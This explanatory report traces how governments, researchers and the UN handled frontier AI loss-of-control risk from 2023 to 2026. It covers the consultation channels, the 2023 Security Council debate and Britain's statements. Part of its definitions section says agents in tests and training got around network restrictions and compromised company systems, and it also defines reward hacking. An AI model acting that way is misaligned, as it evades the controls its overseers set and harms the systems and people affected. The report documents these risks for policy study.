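# States, scientists and NGOs that pressed frontier AI risk at the United Nations

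## How the United Nations takes advice on AI, and what frontier risk means

Since 2023, a small number of governments, artificial intelligence (AI) safety organisations and researchers have asked the United Nations (UN) to address the risk of people losing control of the most capable AI systems. The UN has no agency that licenses or inspects those systems. Its 193 member states hear about the problem through meetings, consultations and expert reports, and occasionally agree on a text about it. Six of these channels matter for the cases that follow. The Security Council and the yearly speeches in the General Assembly are as old as the UN, while the other four began in the 2020s and their rules are not yet settled.

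### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems built on them. The models that qualify change every few months, and few organisations build any that come close. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, counted 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, which gives a rough measure of who builds frontier AI. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models. Most governments that discuss frontier AI at the UN can therefore neither build nor inspect the systems under discussion.

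The Scientific Panel's brief of September 2026 defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. The definition covers cases ranging from an agent that briefly escapes its restrictions to one that nobody can ever shut down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It focuses on the setting in which people deploy a system, because researchers still understand too little about how a system's own capabilities and tendencies contribute.

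Misalignment, the first of Bengio's conditions, means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Training can cause this when a developer rewards a system for a high score and the system learns to raise the score in ways the developer did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. People at the UN use the term more loosely. The Scientific Panel's July 2026 report lists bias and sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of flattering its user) among alignment risks, alongside loss of control, so a delegate who mentions "alignment" may mean something quite mild.

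Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Neither has an agreed UN definition, and the Scientific Panel mentions both terms once, in a list of what people have meant by "AI". People could lose control of AI that is neither. The Panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with software tools. Between May and July 2026, without a human directing the individual steps, agents in tests and training at the company OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

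That incident also shows why speakers so often confuse different dangers. It looked like a cyberattack, but there was no attacker in the usual sense. In deliberate misuse, an attacker has a system carry out a fraud, write malware or help with a pathogen, and the system follows the instructions. The remedies are limits on access and safeguards against bad users. An autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets by itself, may do exactly what its commander wants. The objections to it concern the laws of war and who is responsible for a death. With loss of control, the system does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for, and the question is whether anyone can stop it.

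The distinction matters in practice at the UN because the General Assembly confined the Scientific Panel and its sister forum to the non-military domain when it set them up. The Panel's July report therefore leaves out military AI, lethal autonomous weapons, and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. A speaker who treats AI agents that escape human control and lethal autonomous weapons as one issue is asking these two bodies to discuss a subject outside their mandate. The Security Council and the Assembly's general debate have no such limit.

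### Six channels and their rules

The most open channel for advice was the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in 2021. APNIC's *Understanding the Global Digital Compact* (2023) told the internet community early on that it would not be a treaty. Anyone could submit views until 30 April 2023, alone or for an organisation, through an English-only online form described in the United Nations' *Contribute to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). For each of seven themes, including the regulation of AI, respondents were asked for principles that everyone should follow and commitments to put them into practice. They could also add issues of their own. The UN posted the answers on a public dashboard but kept the right to leave out material it judged irrelevant. The office in charge was not required to reply to submissions,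 but said it might follow up with questions.

The organisers also held live sessions alongside the written round. They gave AI and other emerging technologies a three-hour session on 25 May 2023. In February 2024 they heard states on one day and "stakeholders", the UN's term for groups such as companies, civil society and academics, on the next. Groups of states had five minutes to speak and individual states had three, according to Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024), a machine-generated summary of the recording.

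Guterres opened a second route for advice in October 2023, when he formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its members served in a personal capacity. They invited comments on their interim report in early 2024, and they alone decided which to use. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, reflects what they called a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. Its recommendations were not binding on governments.

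Outside experts speak in the fifteen-member Security Council only by invitation. The state holding the monthly presidency usually picks the subject and proposes the experts, known as briefers, who supply information but have no vote. Members then read out their own statements, which need not address what the briefers said, and the meeting can end without any agreed text. The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member state, but a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, and a briefing does not start that process.

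Outsiders cannot speak in the general debate, the session each September in which leaders of member states and a few observers address the General Assembly. Despite its name, the session consists of speeches without discussion. Each government chooses its own subjects, so an organisation that wants its concern raised there has to persuade a president or foreign minister to include it.

The two newest channels are based on resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under it, the Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may be UN staff. Candidates answer an open call and declare their conflicts of interest, the Secretary-General proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. Guterres proposed his list in February 2026,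 and it included Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, as SpaceDaily reported; the two became co-chairs. The Panel must give the Assembly one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it may also issue briefs on particular subjects. It can consult outside experts informally, but no one has a right to make a submission to it.

Governments disagreed over how much say they should have in the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the Panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such channel. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text that left the Panel's working methods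 open. Oweke compares the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summaries for policymakers and a cycle of reports takes six to seven years. The AI panel first met in March 2026 and published in July. The drawback of this speed is that no government has endorsed the findings, and none has to act on them. Oweke also points out that four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology firms, although nearly all governments had wanted the Panel to be independent of the industry.

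Governments discuss the Panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lasts up to two days a year and also includes other stakeholders. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The Assembly did not ask the first meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026, to produce an agreed text. Loss of control is not among the seven subjects listed in the resolution, but it can be raised under "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems or human oversight. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, must consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities, which feed into a review of the Compact. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

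None of the six channels requires anyone to respond to an outsider. The Scientific Panel comes closest, because its annual report has a fixed place on the Dialogue's agenda and its co-chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year, but this guarantees only that the Panel will be heard.

### From a submission to an adopted text

If an organisation had asked in April 2023 for a sentence in the Compact committing states to prevent loss of control, its request would have gone first to the secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, which compiled submissions into material for member states. The secretariat's guide contained no rule for weighing submissions against each other, and a request that few others shared could go no further than an entry in a database. Even the Secretary-General's own proposals had no special standing. His policy brief of May 2023, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact*,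 went to governments as one input among several.

The work then passed to two co-facilitators, the ambassadors whom the President of the General Assembly appoints to run a negotiation. Rwanda and Sweden held the role first, and Zambia replaced Rwanda in October 2023. The co-facilitators drafted the "zero draft", the text from which bargaining starts. According to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, it ran to 13 pages and already proposed a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue. An idea missing from it could still be added, but a government had to take it up. The revised draft of May 2024 drew on comments from member states and observers, as IISD (2024) reported from the co-facilitators' letter. Stakeholders could still argue their case in online sessions of an hour and a half or two hours in April, May, June and August, but they had no seat in the meetings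 where delegations went through the draft section by section.

Negotiations then moved out of public view. In July 2024 the co-facilitators put a third revision under the silence procedure. Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) explained that delegations had 72 hours to object, and that the text would stand if none did. At least one delegation did. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) complained that this revision, unlike earlier ones, had not been published, and the DNS Research Federation described contributors as unable to see what was in dispute. Under this procedure, only the passages that draw objections reopen, which favours wording already in the draft and makes late additions hard.

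A proposal can also be weakened without being dropped, as happened in the drafts of resolution 79/325 to the paragraph on what the Dialogue should lead to. In June 2025 the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) called for a "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the review of the Compact. The next draft, later that month, went further and called for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance. By 17 July the text called only for a negotiated declaration, and the version the Assembly adopted in August calls only for consultations on common understandings. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) describes this as the most significant change of the last round and reports that the idea of a resolution had been contentious.

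The General Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus when no state asks for a vote, even if some states dislike the text. Any delegation can ask for one. On 26 August 2025, the day the AI resolution passed without a vote, the United States called for a vote on another item, cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. One objector therefore cannot block a resolution in the Assembly, but negotiators who want a text that all 193 members will let through have good reason to soften whatever a determined delegation dislikes.

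It is hard to trace a UN decision back to the advice that influenced it. The scientific panel appears in the Compact's zero draft and in the Advisory Body's final report, and Brazil had called for an international scientific body in the February 2024 consultation, so any of several submissions could have been the source of the idea. We can more safely identify proposals that were dropped. The Advisory Body recommended a dialogue twice a year at which states would voluntarily share significant AI incidents, but the Assembly set up a yearly dialogue whose terms do not mention incidents.

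### The channels by date

| Date | Channel | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | Global Digital Compact | Written submissions close |
| 25 May 2023 | Global Digital Compact | Session on AI for states and stakeholders |
| 18 July 2023 | Security Council | First meeting on AI |
| October 2023 | Advisory Body | Guterres forms it |
| Early 2024 | Advisory Body | Comments on the interim report |
| 12–13 February 2024 | Global Digital Compact | New round of consultations opens |
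| 16 July 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Deadline of the silence procedure, which states break |
| September 2024 | Advisory Body | Final report |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | World leaders adopt it |
| 26 August 2025 | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 |
| 3 March 2026 | Scientific Panel | First meeting |
| 1 July 2026 | Scientific Panel | Preliminary report |
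| 6–7 July 2026 | Global Dialogue | First session, Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | Scientific Panel | Brief on loss of control |
| September 2026 | Security Council | Meeting with heads of AI companies |
| Each September | General debate | Leaders address the General Assembly |

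## The Security Council's first meeting on AI, July 2023

On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. The United Kingdom, which had the presidency that month, chose the subject as part of a wider campaign on AI safety, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. Three people briefed the members: Secretary-General Guterres; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All fifteen members then spoke. The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023) is the verbatim record of the meeting, so we can check which speakers raised the danger of losing control of AI.

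Britain's concept note for the meeting drew members' attention to the misuse of AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the Council, Britain warned that states and armed groups could use AI to spread disinformation and hate speech, strengthen cyberattacks and design biological weapons. Britain also asked members how AI could help the UN's peace work. The preview correctly predicted that members would disagree about whether the Council should discuss AI at all.

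### The three briefings

Guterres told the Council that the creators of generative AI had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, and that ignoring them would be a dereliction of duty. But he described malicious use, disinformation and weapons in more detail, and spent more than half of the speech on how to govern AI. He said this was hard because powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools crossed borders almost without trace, unlike nuclear material, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. He backed calls from some states for a new UN body, and named three models for it: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's civil aviation agency. As a first step, he announced an advisory board, which he formed in October.

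Clark mainly argued that governments could not leave AI development to companies. He recalled that ten years earlier the English company DeepMind had taught a system to play Space Invaders and Pong. By 2023 developers were using the same techniques to beat military pilots in simulated air combat, steady the plasma in fusion reactors and design parts of computer chips. Private firms had the computers, data and money for such work, so he expected them to keep deciding how the technology developed.

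Clark saw two dangers in this. One was misuse, since a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make a biological weapon. The other was unpredictability. He compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding the science of combustion. Users find capabilities that the developer never anticipated, and faults unnoticed during development can appear once a system is in use. This was the closest he came to discussing loss of control. He did not suggest that people might be unable to stop a system, and he did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

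Clark then asked the members to think of AI as a kind of labour that its owners can sell at the speed of a computer and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. Emergency services and armies test people before trusting them with critical work, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. In 2023 there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. This gave companies an information advantage over governments and made it hard for governments to write policies that held developers accountable. Clark concluded that sensible regulation starts with the ability to test a system for a given capability or flaw, and that "grand policy ideas" without measurement would fail.

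The argument is good, because a government can't enforce a limit it can't measure. But Clark left open what should happen when a system fails its test. He asked what kinds of artificial experts the world should allow companies to create, but did not answer. He also proposed no licence, cap or pause, any of which would probably have cost his own company more than an evaluation.

Zeng, who stressed that he was giving his personal view, described existing AI, including chatbots, as information-processing tools with no real understanding, and therefore not truly intelligent. He also told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In his account, the lack of understanding is part of the near-term danger. He said people had found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and that such AI would not even know what humans,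 life and death are. His remarks on diplomacy suggest one way this could happen. He warned that if governments let AI negotiate for them, it could amplify deception and distrust until the result was catastrophic.

Zeng also addressed the long term, arguing that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind and that finding one might take decades. His group's preliminary research suggested that people might first have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. Zeng's own text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), which the Chinese newspaper Global Times ran the next day, is slightly stronger than the official record because he wrote of AI "replacing" humankind as well as causing its extinction. In both versions, the extinction argument takes up a few sentences among longer passages on cultural heritage,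 weapons and nuclear command. Zeng argued that safeguards were missing, but he gave no probability, cited no experiment and did not predict when the lack of safeguards would matter.

He proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security to cover near-term and long-term problems. He thought experts could work more flexibly than diplomats, agree more easily on scientific points and then help members make decisions. None of the fifteen members, including China, took up the idea in their statements. Members came a little closer to Clark's call for testing. China asked for "detection and evaluation" over the whole life of an AI system, and Albania and Russia each mentioned the need to assess risks.

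### What the fifteen members raised

The table lists the members in the order they spoke. "Yes" means that the delegate raised the subject, however briefly. "Loss of control" means people failing to control AI in general. Many delegates demanded that humans stay in charge of weapons, and the table counts that demand under weapons, not loss of control.

| Member | Loss of control | Misuse | Weapons and military use | Disinformation | Unequal access to the technology |
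|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mozambique | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Switzerland | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ghana | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
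| France | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ecuador | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Malta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gabon | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Albania | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All fifteen members brought up misuse. Thirteen mentioned disinformation, and thirteen mentioned weapons or military use, though Mozambique only named warfare among the fields AI could enhance. Only China, Mozambique and Ecuador clearly raised the possibility that people might fail to control AI itself.

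Ecuador was the only member to name the alignment problem. Its ambassador asked how people can make sure that AI's discoveries serve them rather than destroy them, and likened this to the questions that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had faced. He raised it at the end of a speech that was mostly about peacekeeping and autonomous weapons. Ecuador also wanted a legally binding international framework for AI, and did not make this conditional on further evidence.

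Two other delegates touched on the subject. Japan's minister asked whether humanity had the self-discipline to control AI, and answered that human beings "can and should". Albania's ambassador mentioned warnings of a threat to civilisation but attributed them to "more alarmist" people. But he accepted that the engineers who design AI models often cannot explain how the models reach their results.

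Cleverly's statement for the United Kingdom did not explicitly mention loss of control, which is surprising given why Britain had called the meeting. He announced that his country would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn, and he praised its safety researchers. The dangers he listed were disinformation, the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction by states and others, and the effects of AI on deterrence and on accountability for killing in war. He set out four principles, that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient, and explained "secure" partly as "safe and predictable by design". Someone who already knew the safety debate could take that phrase to include loss of control.

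The remaining members had more immediate concerns. France worried above all about cheap mass propaganda, citing campaigns in the Central African Republic and Mali and others accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine. Ghana feared an arms race like the one that followed the splitting of the atom. Malta wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and a global agreement on common standards for responsible use. The United Arab Emirates urged states to agree on rules "before it is too late", but also warned against overregulation because emerging economies need room to innovate. Switzerland described an analysis tool that researchers in Zurich were building for the UN's crisis centre, and Gabon devoted much of its speech to how AI could help peacekeepers.

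Little of the safety argument reached the wider public, although the UN's press release reported Zeng's remark about extinction. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023), a Canadian news report, opened with China's image of a runaway horse and the American warning about repression. It named both outside experts but left out their arguments.

### Mozambique's conditional treaty

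Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, gave the fullest warning from any government that day. He began by saying that only humans had written his statement. He said the pace of AI had raised concerns that it "may no longer be safely controllable", and that this caution was warranted. Some models, he added, had already shown abilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, with risks that included "catastrophic outcomes". He reminded members of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who uses magic to set a broom to work and cannot make it stop.

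Gonçalves exaggerated when he described AI models as self-programming machines in a continuous loop of self-improvement, since human developers still trained and updated them in 2023. But the comparison with the apprentice does not depend on that claim, and it fairly illustrates what researchers mean by loss of control.

Mozambique's first recommendation was that states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. Gonçalves appears to say in the United Nations press release on the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, that credible evidence already exists and that an agreement is therefore crucial. He made no such claim in the verbatim record, which is the better source.

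The proposal suited governments that took the warnings seriously but thought them unproven, because it would have committed them to act later and required nothing of them at the time. But Gonçalves did not say what would count as credible evidence or who would judge it, and in 2023 the UN did not yet have its Scientific Panel. None of the twelve members who spoke after him responded to the idea.

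His other recommendations concerned privacy law and a global digital pact through which advanced countries would share their knowledge with countries at an early stage of AI development. He pointed out that data, computing power, electricity and skills are unevenly spread, and that AI could deepen that inequality. Mozambique's speech expressed both a fear of uncontrollable AI and a wish for a share of its benefits. All three members that clearly raised loss of control also asked for fairer access to digital technology.

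### China, the United States, Russia and Brazil

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, was the second speaker, after Gonçalves, to touch on all five subjects in the table. He wanted to keep AI "from running away from us like a wild horse", to ensure that risks beyond human control never occur, and to guarantee that people can press "the pause button at critical moments". China was also the only member to ask leading technology firms not to develop or use technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

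China also wanted the UN to coordinate AI governance, with developing countries participating fully, but it wanted each state to build a system suited to its own conditions. It accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological progress of others. Zhang did not say who would control the pause button or whether outsiders could check that it worked. He thought the Council could study how AI affects conflicts.

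The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said AI held great promise but could also worsen conflict through disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses. He pointed to voluntary measures at home, including a risk framework from the government's standards institute and President Biden's meeting with AI companies that May. He asked other states to endorse an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and said no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He said the Council already had experience with technologies that have both civilian and military uses, and he welcomed further talks there, including on when and how to act against misuse.

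Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. He said the choice of the Council chamber was "not obvious to us", because the unknowns about AI far outnumbered the knowns and Britain's concept note contained no concrete argument linking AI to international peace and security. He argued that scientists should first establish what the risks were, which would probably take years, and that specialised forums were already discussing autonomous weapons and the security of information technology. He told members that he had asked an AI system the question and that its answer supported his view. The reply he read out began with a statement that AI can pose certain threats to peace and security, and then listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation.

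Polyanskiy said the real danger came from Western governments and technology firms, which he accused of manipulating content and spying on users, and he spoke at length about the digital divide. Russia wanted states rather than industry to write the rules. It also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, in direct answer to Guterres, who had asked for a new UN entity about two hours earlier.

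Brazil reached a similar view of the forum for different reasons. Its ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT and pointed out its imprecisions. He argued that companies had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes, so it was premature to treat it mainly as a security matter. He said the Council should stay ready to respond to incidents but not "overly securitize" the subject, and that the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was the best place for a long-term discussion. He also gave "a very stern warning" about AI combined with weapons of mass destruction, and cited reports that AI-assisted systems could devise new poisons within hours.

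Ghana shared Brazil's view that the wider UN membership should write the principles. Switzerland wanted the Council to monitor AI, with the General Assembly guiding it on the legal framework. Malta and Albania argued with fewer reservations for a Council role. Some governments that doubted the Council was the right forum were not trying to avoid the subject. An advocate who wanted action on loss of control could reasonably have sided with Brazil, because five states can veto Council action.

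### What came of it

The meeting ended after a little over two hours without an agreed text. Council members discussed AI four more times by the end of 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal session on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and the United States convened a formal briefing a year later. Greece and several partners held another informal session in April 2025, and South Korea called the first open debate on AI that September. The Council did not meet specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI, including loss of control, until September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

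By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text of its own devoted to technology, a presidential statement of October 2024 that Switzerland drafted. In it, the Council commits to taking scientific developments in general into account more systematically. Such statements need the agreement of all fifteen members, and the negotiators removed the practical parts. Security Council Report found that earlier drafts apparently encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports and referred to expert advice and partnerships with scientists, much like the expert support Zeng had asked for. The negotiators also dropped a reference to the need to anticipate scientific developments. Four Council members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025, but the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that it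 takes no direct position on how to govern the technology.

The Council never formed Zeng's working group. In March 2026 Security Council Report wrote that the Council lacked any mechanism with the expertise to deal with new technologies, and recommended an informal expert group, which is close to what Zeng had suggested. *Aware but Unwired*, which New York University's Center on International Cooperation published after the Council's informal dialogue on AI of 2 September 2026, still found no systematic way for the Council to draw on outside knowledge of AI. It attributed this to too little agreement among the permanent members to create a dedicated subsidiary body.

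That explains why no formal body exists, but members can start an informal one without such agreement. Britain started an expert group on the protection of civilians in 2009, and Germany and others started one on climate in 2020, both without a formal Council decision. Any member that heard Zeng in 2023 could have tried to do the same for AI.

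## The United Kingdom's case at the UN, 2023 to 2024

Britain was well placed to start such a group. It had a permanent seat on the Security Council, its foreign secretary had chaired the July meeting, and it was preparing a summit on AI safety for the autumn. In September 2023 its deputy prime minister warned the General Assembly that people could lose control of AI. But in April 2023 Britain had asked the UN to avoid new structures for digital policy, and it gave similar advice in 2024.

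### The Compact submission of April 2023

The UK government's *Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) is dated 28 April 2023, two days before written submissions closed. It is fifteen pages long, and AI is the tenth of eleven sections, after human rights, gender, the internet, digital divides, data and online safety. The paper does not mention loss of control. The AI section uses the word "aligned" once, about checking that technologies meet regulatory requirements.

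The section opens with the benefits of AI for medical research, public services and climate science, and calls a good environment for innovation "a societal imperative". It then says that innovation needs safeguards for human rights, security, sustainability and democratic values. Ten requests follow, and the first two are for the Compact to champion the potential of new technologies and to set out a positive vision of life with AI. Bias and discrimination are the only harms that the paper says the Compact should emphasise.

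Britain also recommended that the Compact follow its own approach and manage the risks of AI "in the specific contexts in which it is applied". Under Britain's White Paper on AI regulation, existing regulators would apply five principles to the industries they already oversaw: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a route for people to contest decisions. A central government team would watch for emerging risks, but there would be no new AI regulator.

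That suits a system that screens job applicants, because an employment regulator can recognise a fair decision. It is a poor way to address loss of control, because a general-purpose model has no single context and the danger lies in how the model behaves, whichever industry uses it. Frontier risk would therefore have been hard to fit into the paper even if a British official had wanted to add it.

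Two of the ten requests come closer. Britain wanted the Compact to promote a "secure-by-design approach" for the sake of "safety and predictability", and Cleverly used much the same words in the Security Council that July. Britain also wanted states to share tools for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is throughout its life. Those tools could have included Jack Clark's tests for dangerous capabilities, but the paper does not mention such capabilities.

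Britain told the UN to avoid "creating new structures" because the field was already crowded, and in its section on data it also advised against new UN institutions. It wanted the Compact to leave out lethal autonomous weapons and cyber security because other UN groups were already working on them.

Britain still supported a role for the UN. In the same paper, it asked for a stronger Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy, and for a trial of a UN hub where researchers could share data. It also wanted companies, academics and civil society to attend and contribute to the negotiations between governments, possibly through a joint drafting group.

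Britain's April 2023 submission did not mention loss of control, which is weak evidence of a deliberate choice. The one-sentence expert statement on extinction risk that British ministers later quoted came out a month later, and British policy was still the one set out in the White Paper. Britain's statements in 2024 are a better test, because by then ministers had said publicly that the risk was serious.

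### Dowden's speech to the General Assembly

Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, spoke in the general debate on 22 September 2023 in place of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Sunak blamed a full diary for his absence and was accused of snubbing the event, according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). Dowden opened with the earthquake in Morocco, the floods in Libya and the war in Ukraine, then spent the rest of the speech on AI. The government published the text as *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly* (2023).

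He argued that AI was developing too fast for governments to regulate it after the fact, as they usually had with new technologies. It had changed a great deal in a few months, he said, and the leading companies openly aimed to build superintelligence, which some of their staff thought was only a few years away. Governments would have to develop "guardrails, regulation and governance" in parallel with the technology, and global regulation was already falling behind.

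Dowden said the guardrails were meant to address known harms, such as hackers stealing bank details, deepfakes aimed at voters and states suppressing their own people. They were also meant for "agentic frontier AI", advanced systems that act on their own, which he said might surpass humanity's collective intelligence and defy its understanding. He said the technology's creators could not explain why it acted as it did or predict what it would do next. He concluded that the main risks would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives", where misadventure means accidents.

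This went well beyond anything Britain had told the UN before. Dowden concluded, as Cleverly in July had not, that keeping a system away from criminals is not enough if its developers can't predict how it will behave. But he gave no evidence that systems able to escape human control were close. He relied on the expert statement that governments should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He exaggerated in calling this an "expert consensus". Hundreds of experts had signed the statement, but five weeks later his prime minister acknowledged "a real debate" in which some experts thought the danger would never materialise.

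Dowden praised the voluntary commitments that leading developers had made, but he did not think they would be enough. He said firms and countries were in a race, and each would push as far and as fast as it could. "Tech companies must not mark their own homework," he said, and only states could offer real reassurance on national security. He presented Britain's new Frontier AI Taskforce as the first body of its kind. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its job was to develop external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its faults. Dowden hoped the taskforce would become permanent, with "an international offer" to other countries.

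Dowden ruled out slowing AI development. Some experts had pleaded for a halt earlier in the year, but he did not believe "we can hold back the tide". His main remedies were therefore testing and shared understanding. Like Clark two months earlier, he did not say what a government should do with a system that fails its test.

Dowden's last step was cooperation among states, and he said the most important actions would be international. He argued that AI required "a new form of multilateralism" because technology companies now had the influence of countries. He said the AI Safety Summit in November would begin this work by examining cyberattacks, threats to biosecurity and "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves", and that governments would afterwards have to meet more than once a year.

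The UN had only a small part in this plan. Dowden promised to work with "like-minded allies in the United Nations", and through the G7 group of rich democracies, the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. Peltz (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Britain uses UN speech*, that Guterres had told the Assembly three days before Dowden spoke that he was about to appoint his advisory board on AI. Dowden did not mention the board. He called AI "a bracing test for the multilateral system" but did not ask the Assembly for a resolution, a study or a new body. Peltz read the speech as a British bid to lead the world's response to AI, and the text supports that reading.

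### Britain in UN rooms in 2024

Negotiations on the Compact gave Britain a chance to put Dowden's warning into a UN text. At the first session considered here, on 29 February 2024, governments discussed a draft outline. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the British delegate asked for a clear and succinct document, principles on responsible innovation and inclusion, and follow-up through existing UN processes, but did not mention AI by name.

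The outline partly explains this, because the co-facilitators had left the AI chapter blank while talks continued elsewhere in the UN. Other delegations raised AI anyway. Costa Rica wanted the Compact to distinguish safe AI from unsafe AI, and said no multilateral framework existed to guide how companies and universities develop AI. South Korea told the meeting about the AI summit it would host, the successor to Britain's.

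Those other talks concerned the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. Britain was among the 54 co-sponsors that joined the American statement of 14 March 2024, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The statement promotes "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI as a way to reduce poverty and improve health, food supplies, energy and education. It says AI should be reliable, explainable and respectful of human rights, and does not raise the possibility of people losing control of it. The Assembly adopted the resolution a week later without a vote, with more than 120 co-sponsors, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

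On 5 April, the co-facilitators presented the zero draft, which proposed a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), the British delegate called the AI proposals ambitious and said governance decisions should rest on evidence. The delegate said governments would need "further detail and substantive discussion" before creating permanent structures such as the panel and the dialogue. Britain also doubted that writing common definitions and standards through the UN was the best use of everyone's energy, and asked for "compelling evidence" that new funds, platforms and structures were necessary.

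Other rich countries reacted in much the same way. The United States wanted "rigorous analysis" before any recommendation for UN governance of AI, Switzerland asked for a study of the gaps in existing arrangements, and Canada was "deeply concerned" by the number of new bodies. The developing countries of the G77 considered the AI proposals "a good basis", though they too said new bodies should fill real gaps. Costa Rica welcomed the panel and the dialogue but asked where the decisions they were supposed to inform would be taken.

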